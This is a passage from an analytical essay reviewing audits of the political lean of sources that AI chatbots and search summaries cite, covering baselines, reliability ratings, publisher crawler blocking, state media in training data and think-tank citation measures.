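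Only 2,281 of the queries, or 4%, came from a collection of controversial questions. The others were topics trending in the summer of 2025 and questions related to them. Depending on the system, only 9% to 29% of the cited websites had a rating. Wikipedia made up about a third of the rated citations, so its rating strongly affects every average.

Zhang and colleagues single out Gemini and Grok. Gemini cited sources scoring below −5 in 6.4% of cases. They call Grok the least neutral because the sources in only 16% of its answers averaged exactly zero. An average of exactly zero is an odd test of neutrality, since an answer that cites one source at −0.5 fails, while an answer that cites an extreme website from each side can pass. Grok also cited no website in 82% of its answers, so its result is based on the other 18%.

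Other researchers have directly compared AI with ordinary search, and most of their results show the opposite. Aral and colleagues compared the sources in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of a results page, with the ordinary results for the same queries. The summaries cited fewer left-leaning websites and more centrist and right-leaning ones. The ratings of political lean again covered only about a fifth of the websites, and few of the queries were about politics.

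Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, used more political topics. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked three models for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war, US tariffs and sea-level rise, and compared the outlets with those in Google News. In the paper's May 2026 revision, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cited outlets further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cited outlets slightly further to the left.

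The lists show some of the reasons. Google News showed The New York Times and The Guardian more often than the models did, while Claude often listed official bodies and campaign groups, such as the White House and the American Civil Liberties Union. Describing the user to the model as left- or right-wing, rich or poor, male or female, young or old didn't change the findings. However, the models are now several generations old, and the findings concern lists of recent articles rather than answers to contested questions.

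Yang describes another comparison, in which Jaidka and Furniturewala used over 80,000 queries in 11 countries. In it, an AI search tool built on GPT-4o was slightly less left-leaning than Google News and cited more low-quality sources.

AI systems' citations lean left of zero but, apart from Gemini's, don't seem to lean further left than Google's. Someone who switched from Google to a chatbot in 2025 would probably not have seen a more left-leaning set of outlets.

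### Counting parties instead of newspapers

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) did not consider the lean of sources in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, and their results were quite different. Their audit covered the weeks before the 2024 elections to the European Parliament and the US presidency. They sent neutral queries such as "european parliament parties" to four search engines, and longer questions to Copilot and ChatGPT. They then counted how often the headlines, web addresses and chatbot answers mentioned each party, politician or issue.

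In five European countries, all four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. Damião and colleagues compared the mentions with votes, polls and news coverage rather than assuming that every party deserves equal attention. Google's share of mentions for the radical right was 32 percentage points above its share of the vote in 2019, 30 points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of news coverage. The last two figures imply that the radical right's share of news coverage was itself about 13 points above its share in the polls. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than votes or polls would justify, but not more than the news did.

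In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results were ones that matter more to Republican voters, or 62% with the economy excluded. Results from the other search engines and the chatbots were more balanced.

Damião and colleagues' findings on mentions of the radical right don't contradict the source audits, because a left-leaning newspaper's worried article about the rise of the far right counts as one left-leaning source and can mention the radical right several times. They didn't measure tone, and they accept that many mentions may be negative or come from left-leaning outlets, but they argue that visibility helps parties whatever the tone. Their evidence on chatbots is thin, with 128 answers for Europe and 77 for the United States, and the version of ChatGPT they used couldn't search the web, so it retrieved no sources.

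### One set of citations, four baselines

The disagreements between these audits are partly about facts and partly about the baseline. An invented example can separate the two. Suppose that news outlets have published 1,000 articles on the minimum wage, and that an AI system's answers cite 60 of them: 20 from left-leaning outlets, 30 from the centre and 10 from right-leaning ones. On the Citation Preference Index that is

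(20 − 10) / (20 + 10) × 100 = 33.

| Baseline | Left, centre, right | Index of the baseline | How the 60 citations look |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even split | Equal left and right | 0 | Tilted left |
| All published news | 250, 350, 400 | −23 | Tilted further left |
| Reliable news only | 200, 300, 100 | 33 | Not tilted |
| Ordinary search results | 50, 40, 10 | 67 | Tilted right |

The citations are the same in every row.

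The easiest baseline is an even split between left-leaning and right-leaning sources. Anyone who calls a negative average "left-leaning" is implicitly using it. This baseline assumes that both sides have published equal amounts of useful material on the question, which may be false. It also depends on where the scale's zero is.

Comparing citations with all published news avoids the first assumption, but it gives more weight to publishers that put out more articles. A publisher can therefore shift the baseline with thousands of cheaply produced articles that add no evidence. None of the source audits above uses this baseline. The closest is Damião and colleagues' comparison of party mentions with news coverage.

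Ordinary search results are the right baseline for finding out whether the sources AI cites change what people see. But the comparison can't show that either set of sources is fair, because earlier audits of Google, which Yang reviews, found that it also favored left-leaning outlets. An AI system that cited the same sources as Google would have the same lean, and the comparison would show no difference.

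Reliable news is the baseline closest to what most users presumably want, but it is the hardest to agree on because someone has to rate the outlets' reliability.

The Icelandic study of answers about the European Union, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, used another baseline, the national population. It scored each outlet by the share of its audience on the right minus the share on the left. Across 153 references, the outlets the system cited leaned right, with a score of +0.17 against about zero for the population.

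The lean disappeared in a second run a few days later. The researchers put the same questions to the same model with a nearly identical prompt, but had it return its citations as a structured list instead of writing them into the answer. The score was −0.01, and RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, received 50 citations after receiving none in the first run. If such a small technical change can remove a lean of this size, the result of a single audit may not apply even to the same product in a slightly different form.

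### Are reliable outlets further to the left?

People who defend the citation patterns can argue that the systems choose reliable outlets and that reliable outlets in the United States happen to sit left of centre on most scales. The audits give this some support. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) scored the sources that OpenAI's search models cited when they checked political claims. They were mostly left-leaning and highly reliable. The most cited was PolitiFact, a fact-checking website with a reliability score of 100 from the rating company NewsGuard and a lean of −0.3. (That lean would put PolitiFact in the centre under Yang's cut-offs, although both studies use the same lean scores.)

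Critics can reply that the reliability ratings have the same political lean, but part of this concern is minor. According to Aral and colleagues, Media Bias/Fact Check bases its rating of factual reporting on failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). Only one-sidedness openly overlaps with political bias, and it counts against outlets on both the left and the right.

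Critics have a stronger case against failed fact checks, because fact-checkers choose which claims to check. If they check right-leaning outlets more often, those outlets will fail more checks even if both sides make the same number of mistakes. PolitiFact's own score shows that Democrats share it more than Republicans do. This doesn't show that its verdicts are unfair. Democrats may share it because it finds more false claims among Republicans, and it may find more because Republicans make more.

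In the minimum-wage example, the result depends on this dispute. If the raters had wrongly marked 100 right-leaning articles as unreliable, the true pool of reliable news would be 200 left-leaning, 300 centre and 200 right-leaning articles. Its index would be 0 instead of 33, and the same 60 citations would lean left after all.

Using several raters is only a partial check on bias, because raters can disagree, and those that agree may share a bias. By Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini cited more factual outlets than Google News, Claude slightly less factual ones, and Gemini about the same. By a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain, all three models cited more reliable outlets than Google News, so the two raters disagree about Claude.

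The Icelandic researchers had the same problem with human experts. Their reviewers most often flagged outlets whose audiences lean right and nationalist. The researchers concede that the reviewers, who were specialists in EU affairs, might have pro-EU views that influenced these judgments. The Icelandic public also rated the same outlets low on political independence, which gives the reviewers some support, but a partisan outlet can still get its facts right.

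A rightward lean in cited sources can accompany either higher or lower reliability. The outlets GPT-4o-mini cited were further right and more factual than those in Google News. In Aral and colleagues' data, AI Overviews were also further right than ordinary search results, but they cited more low-credibility websites.

Quality probably explains part of the lean. For it to explain all of Yang's result, left-leaning outlets would have to supply 20 to 48 times as much reliable and relevant news as right-leaning ones. That ratio seems too high, even allowing for the foreign outlets that inflate the left-leaning share. A fairer test would include only outlets that both sides accept as reliable. In the example, the system cited 20 of the 200 reliable left-leaning articles and 10 of the 100 reliable right-leaning ones, which is 10% of each, so reliability would account for the whole lean. If it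 had cited 28 and 2, or 14% and 2%, something else would have to contribute to the lean.

### What an outlet's score says about one article

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how far an article's slant can be from its outlet's score. The researchers collected 13,777 political articles from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning American outlets, and had GPT-5.2 rate each article's slant from its text.

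The model rated 8,381 articles (61%) as neutral, 2,919 as left-leaning and 2,477 as right-leaning. At most 5,000 of the articles came from centrist outlets. Even if all of those were neutral, at least 38% of the articles from left- and right-leaning outlets must have been neutral too. An audit based on outlet scores would count these neutral articles as partisan citations. The model's ratings matched human judgment only 80% of the time in a small check, but the gap is too large for rating errors alone to explain.

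Scores for whole websites can also err in the other direction, because they don't separate newsroom reporting from contributed opinion. The Icelandic news site Vísir has a good reputation for independence, yet reviewers flagged several of its pages as untrustworthy. All of those pages were opinion pieces contributed by members of the public.

A centre rating doesn't guarantee neutrality. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) stress that "center" only describes a position relative to other outlets. They found slanted facts in centre articles too, though fewer than in other articles.

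Outlet scores also leave out most citations, because 91% of those in Yang's data didn't go to news outlets. On the minimum wage, for example, the most important sources may be academic studies and government reports, which an audit of news outlets doesn't count.

### From citations to answers

Even a perfect measure of the cited articles' political lean wouldn't show which way the answer leans, so the Icelandic researchers recommend that reviewers judge the balance of the whole answer separately. Two 2026 studies compare the slant of the sources with the slant of the text AI wrote from them.

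Xia and colleagues had the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser summarize each of their articles. On average, the summaries were less slanted than the articles for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and 95% of neutral articles got a neutral summary.

The softening was uneven, however. The browsers toned down 41% of the articles that favored Republicans but only 23% of those critical of them. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. Critical articles about Republicans outnumbered favorable ones by 5 to 1 before summarizing and by about 6.6 to 1 afterwards, excluding the few summaries that added a stance the article lacked. Readers of the summaries would therefore see less partisanship overall, but what remained would be slightly more lopsided. Xia and colleagues suspect that the uneven softening comes from how articles express praise and criticism,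 not from a political preference.

Each of those summaries used a single article, whereas Lai and colleagues tested answers that combine several. They gave models a question with one left-leaning, one centre and one right-leaning article about the same event, then split each answer into separate facts. An automatic system, which the researchers had checked against human judgments, labeled a fact as slanted, even a true one, if only one side had reported it and including it could sway a reader.

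The table shows how many of each side's slanted facts the newer models repeated on 500 questions. Each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points.

| Model | From the left-leaning article | From the centre article | From the right-leaning article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 47% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54% | 66% | 62% |
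| Qwen3-8B | 55% | 64% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 65% | 64% |

All six models repeated the smallest share of slanted facts from the left-leaning article. Yet in Dai and colleagues' experiment, two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were slightly more likely to cite left-leaning articles. A model can apparently cite one side's outlets more often and still repeat less of that side's slant.

These results are only suggestive. All the models answered the same 500 questions, so a quirk of those questions would affect every model's results. The models could also have repeated a smaller share of the slanted facts in left-leaning articles but a larger number of them, if those articles contained more slanted facts to begin with. Human judges agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted. On the full set of 1,907 questions, four older models repeated slanted facts from right-leaning articles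 0.9 to 3.1 points more often than those from centre articles, and the gap wasn't significant for any single model. Lai and colleagues call this selective amplification, which seems too strong for gaps of that size.

A clearer pattern in their data is that the six newer models repeated 41% to 66% of the slanted facts in the articles but only 35% to 39% of the neutral ones. The two shares aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers merged duplicates among the neutral facts. Still, balancing the articles didn't remove slant from the answers, which kept a good deal of it from each of the three directions.

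Neither study recorded which sources a system chose to cite, so the relationship between the lean of citations and the lean of answers in live products remains unmeasured. Researchers could measure it with answers they already have. They would ask people who can't see the references to rate the political lean of each answer, then compare those ratings with the lean of the cited articles.

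## How access, language and state media shape what is cited

Citations can lean to one side even if neither the search tool nor the model prefers that side, because some publishers block AI systems from their websites. Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning outlets have each published ten equally good articles on the minimum wage, and AI systems can't read five of the right-leaning ones. A model that picked at random from the other fifteen would, on average, cite two left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, which is a Citation Preference Index of 33.

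### Which publishers keep AI systems out

Publishers usually use a public file, robots.txt, to set which pages crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may read, though crawlers can ignore it. Some AI companies use separate crawlers for training and for search, so a publisher can block one and allow the other. According to FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent*, 39 of 70 large publishers fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in July 2026, but only 16 fully blocked the crawler that finds pages for ChatGPT's search answers. Publishers with a licensing deal may also supply articles directly, so an AI system may have access to a publisher's articles even if its crawler is blocked.

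Some figures on blocking sound more drastic than they are. *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that about 71% of nearly 100 top British and American news sites block crawlers that fetch pages for live answers. But this apparently includes any site that blocks at least one of four such crawlers. Among the 50 biggest sites, 32 allowed Perplexity's crawler and 24 allowed ChatGPT's.

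The sites that blocked every crawler in that analysis are politically mixed. They include The New York Times and HuffPost, but also The Telegraph, the Daily Mail and the New York Post. Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report allowed them all, yet right-leaning outlets get few citations in audits. Blocking is therefore probably not the main reason AI citations lean left in the United States.

The difference between reliable and unreliable sites is clearer. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares 3,369 news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reliable with 710 that it rates as sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reliable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reliable sites was 23% in September 2023.

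A website's server can also refuse a crawler regardless of the rules in the file, and here the gap between reliable and misinformation sites was smaller. About a quarter of each group refused one of Anthropic's crawlers, although reliable sites refused another more often (18% against 10%). The researchers didn't check what models read or cite. In Yang's data from the same spring, few news citations went to low-quality outlets, so misinformation sites don't seem to have gained many citations by being open to crawlers.

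### British news with and without the BBC

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, tested four AI tools on 100 news queries in October and November 2025. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the BBC, Britain's most popular and most trusted news outlet, didn't appear in any answers from ChatGPT or Gemini. The table also includes figures from Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands led by BBC* (2026).

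| Tool | Most-cited news outlet | That outlet's share of the tool's news citations | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 0% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 0% |

On average, 34% of a tool's news citations went to a single outlet.

Google's Gemini and AI Overviews provide the best evidence that access matters. A publisher could keep its articles out of Gemini without losing its place in Google's search results, but at the time it couldn't do the same for AI Overviews. The BBC was missing from Gemini but dominated AI Overviews. Perplexity cited the BBC even though the BBC blocks its crawlers. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt but also works with outside crawlers. OpenAI said in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* that it respects the choice of publishers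 such as BBC News to stay out of ChatGPT's answers.

The effect of licences is harder to establish. The Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, but it also appeared in 53% of Gemini's, so the deal can't be the whole explanation. Allowing crawlers doesn't guarantee citations either. GB News allows every crawler in Tobitt's list, but ChatGPT cited it in 3% of answers.

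Access can still produce a political lean. AllSides rates The Guardian as left-leaning, while The Telegraph and the Daily Mail, both on the right, block AI crawlers. ChatGPT cited The Telegraph in 4% of answers and the Daily Mail in none. But IPPR's queries also covered celebrities and sport, so they don't show what happens on contested questions. IPPR also wants AI companies to pay for news, and these findings help its case.

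### Who gets credit for Canadian reporting

A paywall can keep a newspaper from being cited in an AI answer that still uses its reporting. Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested this at McGill University in *AI News Audit*, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

They first asked models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. For stories from before a model's training ended, 74% of the answers showed at least partial knowledge, and 92% of those credited no source. The 74% is too high because it includes guesses. OpenAI's cheaper model seemed to have some knowledge of 72% of the stories from *after* its training, but most of those answers were wrong.

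Accuracy is better evidence that the models had learned the news. It fell from 37% for earlier stories to 11% for later ones among the cheaper models, and from 48% to 7% among the most capable models. The models must have learned a good deal of Canadian news in training, though some of it may have come from news agencies or Wikipedia rather than the newspapers themselves.

Bridgman and Owen turned on search in the cheaper models and asked them about 140 recent articles. When the question mentioned neither an outlet nor sources, 52% of the answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian outlet in the text. Readers who judge a source by its name often had to look at the link to find it. When the question named the outlet and asked for sources, between 74% and 97% of answers named it, depending on the model, but the models could simply repeat the name from the question.

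The answers covered distinctive details from 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones. Models mostly seem to have found the same news elsewhere. In one check, the consumer version of Claude found facts from the Toronto Star's reporting on a cancelled condo project and credited them to Toronto Life, which is free to read. An audit of that answer would record Toronto Life's lean score, even though the Toronto Star did the original reporting.

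### The language of the question

Language can also narrow the range of sources that AI systems cite. In an early example, researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in English, German, Swedish, and traditional and simplified Chinese. Copilot drew disproportionately on British and American media such as The Economist and the BBC, even when asked in languages other than English, according to Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* (2025).

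In Swedish, Copilot cited none of the country's major commercial news outlets, although they had covered the election. It often used Swedish Wikipedia and foreign think tanks instead. The researchers blame the Swedish publishers' decision to block AI crawlers. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why English-language sources dominated in general.

An outlet's size may matter as well as its language. University of Sydney's *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows* describes how Copilot also favored dominant international sources over regional and independent media in Australia, even though most Australian media publish in English. Copilot has changed a great deal since the Taiwan study, which is now mainly of historical interest, but the problem it describes could arise with any system. A Swede who asks about Taiwan and gets accurate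 citations of British newspapers still sees the dispute mostly as British editors see it.

### State-aligned media and three conflicts

Governments that want foreigners to read their news have little reason to charge for it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, argues that this gives them an advantage in AI answers. For *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions between China and Taiwan. State-aligned media appeared in 57% of responses. Of these outlets, Al Jazeera, which gets most of its funding from the government of Qatar, was cited most often, 228 times.

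The 57% figure for state-aligned media is hard to interpret because of how FDD appears to have counted. The memo lists 171 questions, so three chatbots would have given 513 answers, and 228 citations could appear in at most 44% of them. Yet FDD says the chatbots cited Al Jazeera 52% of the time, so it probably counted the questions for which at least one chatbot did. If it calculated the 57% in the same way, someone who used only one chatbot would encounter state-aligned media less often than the memo suggests, and only about 5% of the questions would have produced another state-aligned source without Al Jazeera.

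A lot therefore depends on whether Al Jazeera belongs on the list. FDD includes it because of its funding, its ties to Qatar's ruling family and the country's lack of press freedom. It leaves out the BBC, which also gets public money, because the BBC has editorial independence. The distinction is reasonable, but FDD's own experts decided how to classify each outlet. Their list ranges from Russia's TASS and China's People's Daily to the South China Morning Post and Singapore's Channel News Asia.

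The list also contains official documents and websites, such as China's constitution and the sites of the Kremlin and the Chinese foreign ministry. FDD's neutral questions include one about Russia's stated justifications for invading Ukraine and one about China's position on the war. A good answer to either might well cite the government concerned, and FDD would count that as citing state-aligned media.

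Every prompt ended with "Cite your sources", which probably increased the number of citations. This matters because a single state-aligned source is enough for an answer to count. If a share *p* of all citations goes to such sources, and each citation is independent of the others, an answer with *n* citations has at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each citation independently has a 10% chance (*p*) of being to a given type of source, an answer with three citations has a 27% chance of citing that type at least once, and an answer with eight has a 57% chance. So even when 57% of answers cite that type of source, nine in ten citations could be to other sources.

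An answer can also differ from the source it cites. FDD found that answers were often milder than the pages they cited. In its main example, ChatGPT said that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza and linked to an Al Jazeera article whose headline put "no-go zones" at 70%. FDD considers this a danger because people who click to check a claim will find more extreme material. The concern is fair, but few people click, and in this example ChatGPT did not repeat its source's figure.

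FDD attributes the pattern mainly to free access. Al Jazeera has more than a million free articles and doesn't block the main search crawlers. But ChatGPT cited Al Mayadeen, an outlet linked to Hezbollah, on three questions for which Google's first 100 results didn't include it. Google could presumably read those pages too, so the way a system ranks pages must also affect what it cites. FDD chose these examples because they were striking, so they may not be typical.

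The memo reports that when FDD sent the neutral Gaza questions through the companies' interfaces for software developers instead of the chat pages, the share of questions that brought up Al Jazeera fell from 70% to 45%, and citations of Turkey's state news agency fell from 14 to 2. Researchers often use the developer interfaces because they are faster, so their audits may miss some of what ordinary users see.

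FDD takes sides in these conflicts. Its memo calls Turkey's government "Hamas-supporting" and describes the citations as a national security threat. FDD wants AI companies to rank state-aligned media lower and the US government to use its contracts to demand more transparency about citations. That doesn't make the data wrong, and FDD has published both its prompts and its data, so others could recount the citations with a shorter list.

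### Influence without a citation

State media can also affect what a model writes without appearing among the sources it cites. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for text from the Chinese state in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. They compared its Chinese-language pages with about 730,000 news articles that the government had scripted or selected for an official app. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% for some political topics.

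Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news website. The rest had spread to other sites, which a list of state-aligned outlets like FDD's wouldn't include.

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, a small model from Meta, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

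Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on ChatGPT or Claude, so the researchers compared languages instead. If Chinese state media had influenced a commercial model, its answers should favor the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. Nine assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each came from, and picked the Chinese one as more favorable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time.

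Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to describe governments more favorably in the local language where the press was less free. The models in the published study are old, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the researchers got similar results when they repeated the tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5.

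The evidence for commercial models is indirect. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China regardless of state instructions, and a small model that has just been trained on thousands of scripted articles may be affected more than one trained on them among billions of other pages. The researchers acknowledge that the results of each study could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains them all together. They found no evidence that governments had set out to influence the models.

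An audit of citations would miss influence that comes through training data. If a system wrote an answer from what it had learned in training and then added links to well-regarded newspapers, the audit would record excellent sources, even though the answer didn't come from them.

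## Think tanks as sources in contested answers

IPPR and FDD, which ran two of the audits of AI citations, are think tanks, meaning they study public policy and try to influence it. AI systems also cite think tanks as sources. Think tank reports are usually free, and they suit someone who wants an answer on a topic like the minimum wage without reading many economics papers.

### What the name tells a reader

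Some think tanks do research on contract, often for governments, and try to stay out of party politics. Others exist to promote a political outlook, and a few work closely with one party's legislators. Their money can come from government contracts, foundations, companies, trade unions or individual donors. Readers can't tell a think tank's purpose, party ties or funding from a phrase like "according to the Economic Policy Institute."

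A reader could easily confuse the Economic Policy Institute, which is on the left, with the Employment Policies Institute, which is on the right, because they have the same initials and both publish on the minimum wage.

Think tanks also use many of the same terms as universities, such as "institute", "center" and "fellow". Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, says that several prominent conservative think tanks copied features such as fellows from the centre-left establishment but dropped its commitment to technocratic scholarship. Conservatives would dispute the claim about scholarship. But if the think tanks copied these features deliberately, someone expected the features to impress people.

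Think tanks deserve some of the respect they receive as sources. In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) traced citations among about 2 million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited documents that drew on scientific research, those documents came from think tanks more often than from other government bodies or international organizations. But congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control.

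### Measuring slant by who gets quoted

If politicians quote think tanks that agree with them, journalists may too. *A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) opens with an anecdote about a reporter whose editors had rejected his story as opinion. The editors told him to find other people who would make the same points and to write the article in those people's words.

Groseclose and Milyo counted how often 20 American news outlets cited each of 200 think tanks and interest groups, and how often members of Congress did so between 1993 and 2002. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, already scored members on their votes, from about 0 for the most conservative to about 100 for the most liberal. Groseclose and Milyo gave each outlet the score of a member who would cite the groups in the same proportions.

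In the model, the probability that a member with score *x* chooses a particular think tank for a citation is

exp(*a* + *b* × *x*),

divided by the sum of the same expression for all the think tanks. Each think tank has its own *a* and *b*. A higher *b* means that liberals prefer it more, and *a* covers everything else that makes it worth citing, such as a reputation for good research. The model assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for reporters as for politicians.

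Suppose there are only two think tanks, the Maple Institute and the Oak Institute, and that members of Congress cite them like this:

| Member's score | Maple citations for each Oak citation |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1 |
| 60 | 2 |
| 80 | 4 |

Groseclose and Milyo score newspapers by comparing their citations with those of members of Congress, so a newspaper that cites Maple and Oak equally often doesn't get a centrist score. It gets 40, which puts it to the right of the average American voter, whom they place at 50.1. A newspaper that cites Maple twice as often as Oak gets 60, and one at 50.1 would cite Maple about 1.4 times as often as Oak.

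Eighteen of the 20 real outlets scored to the left of 50.1, and the average was 62.6. The New York Times scored 73.7, Fox News' *Special Report* 39.7 and the Washington Times 35.4. The Wall Street Journal scored highest, at 85.1, though that score excludes its conservative opinion pages. The average Democrat in Congress scored 84.3 and the average Republican 16.1, so every outlet except the Journal scored between the two party averages.

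News outlets cited the Brookings Institution 1,392 times and the conservative Heritage Foundation 288 times, a ratio of almost 5 to 1. Members of Congress cited Heritage slightly more often than Brookings, 369 times to 320.

Groseclose and Milyo stress that their notion of bias has nothing to do with accuracy. They think journalists rarely state falsehoods but often choose true facts that one side is more likely to mention. The two invented minimum-wage answers have the same problem.

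### Why the result is disputed

Nyhan's main objection is that reporters and politicians cite think tanks for different reasons. Reporters often need an expert on a technical subject. If more of these experts work at left-leaning groups, reporters will cite those groups more than a politician with the same views would.

Suppose, in the example, that centrist reporters cite Maple twice as often as centrist politicians do, purely for its expertise. The ratio rises from 1.4 to 2.8, and the newspaper's score rises from 50 to 70 with no change in its politics. Citing Maple only about 1.5 times as often as politicians do would produce a gap of 12.5 points, the distance between the average outlet and the average voter.

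Marketing could have a similar effect. Nyhan (2005) pointed out that Heritage has an elaborate operation for getting its material to conservative members of Congress. If those members then quote Heritage more than the press does, the model counts the difference as liberal bias in the press.

Groseclose and Milyo reply that such differences could push the scores either way. Their results also changed little when they allowed for possible signs of quality, such as staff with titles like "fellow" or "economist". Nyhan answers that these signs put the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, in the same category as RAND.

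Groseclose has also defended the scores by comparing them with another measure of slant, which counts phrases typical of each party. The comparison offers little support because only six outlets appear in both measures, and leaving out a single newspaper changes the correlation greatly. It is 0.36 for all six, 0.94 without the Wall Street Journal, and −0.90 if the Washington Times is left out instead.

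The scores also depend on the period. The New York Times data cover ten months around the September 11 attacks, and the Wall Street Journal data only four months in 2002. Gasper (2011), in *Shifting Ideologies?*, reanalyzed the data in four-year periods and found that all the outlets he examined looked more moderate or conservative in the later ones. According to Puglisi and Snyder, writing for the economics website VoxEU, Gasper also showed that the liberal lean essentially disappears when the National Taxpayers Union is removed from the data. Members of Congress cited the group 566 times and the news outlets cited it 63 times.

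Puglisi and Snyder compared newspapers with voters directly, using the papers' endorsements on state ballot measures. The average newspaper's position was almost exactly that of its state's median voter. Newspapers were more liberal than voters on social issues but tended to be more conservative on economic ones, including the minimum wage. Endorsements come from the opinion pages, but Puglisi and Snyder found that news pages had almost the same lean.

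The statistician Gelman (2007) accepts many of the criticisms but is more positive about the study, because media bias is hard to measure at all. He doubts that "bias" is the right word, since Groseclose and Milyo don't measure distance from the truth. His doubt seems fair, because they showed that the press and Congress cited different groups, but not that politics was the reason.

### Applying the method to AI answers

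To score an AI system this way, a researcher would collect its citations of think tanks, leave out those that only criticize the think tank, and find the member of Congress who cites the most similar mix of think tanks. Groseclose and Milyo aimed for at least 300 citations per outlet. If one citation in fifty went to a think tank and each answer had eight citations, reaching 300 would take about 1,900 answers from each system.

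The assumption about motives would be even harder to defend for AI systems than it was for newspapers, because an AI system's citations depend on what its search tool returns and which websites allow its crawler. Neither factor affects which sources a senator cites in a speech.

Another difference is that a newspaper chooses its subjects, while a chatbot's user chooses them. If a newspaper runs many stories on racism and quotes the NAACP, a civil rights group, in each, the method counts this toward its slant. For a chatbot, a researcher would have to compare answers about the minimum wage, for example, with recent speeches about the minimum wage.

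The scores could still be misleading. The American Civil Liberties Union, usually seen as liberal, scored 49.8 in the original data because conservatives often quoted its opposition to a campaign finance bill. Republican Senator Mitch McConnell alone made more than an eighth of the citations to it in Congress.

### Five models rate 26 think tanks

In *AI Models Rate ‘Right’ Think Tanks Lower in Terms of Morality*, Pinto, Gailes and Chew (2025), of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), asked five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek to rate 26 prominent American think tanks on 12 criteria. The table shows the average ratings out of 5.

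| | Nearer the centre | Further from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Right | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Right-leaning think tanks scored 0.5 or 0.6 points lower than their left-leaning counterparts, and think tanks further from the centre scored 0.5 or 0.6 points lower than more moderate ones on the same side. A simple preference for the left can't explain why the left group scored below the centre-left and level with the centre-right. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative watchdog, reported that all five chatbots "favored leftist think tanks", a description that omits the tie between the left and centre-right groups.

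The gap between the centre-left and the right was widest on objectivity (3.4 against 1.8), followed by research quality (4.4 against 3.0) and moral integrity (3.8 against 2.8).

The models' ratings were highly correlated. Pinto and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias comes from how the models work in general, not from a single company, user data or web searches. But agreement isn't evidence of bias, because models trained on much the same writing would agree whether that writing was unfair to conservatives or right-leaning think tanks did weaker research.

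AEI has a stake in these ratings because it was one of the think tanks in the low-scoring right group, along with Heritage and the America First Policy Institute. That doesn't make the ratings wrong, but the averages also depend on which think tanks were classed as "right" and which as "centre-right", and moving a few would change both. Raters disagree about AEI itself. AllSides rates it Lean Right, with low or initial confidence, while Media Bias/Fact Check puts it in the "Right" category, at 6.0 on its ten-point scale, and rates its factual reporting as mixed.

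### From ratings to citations

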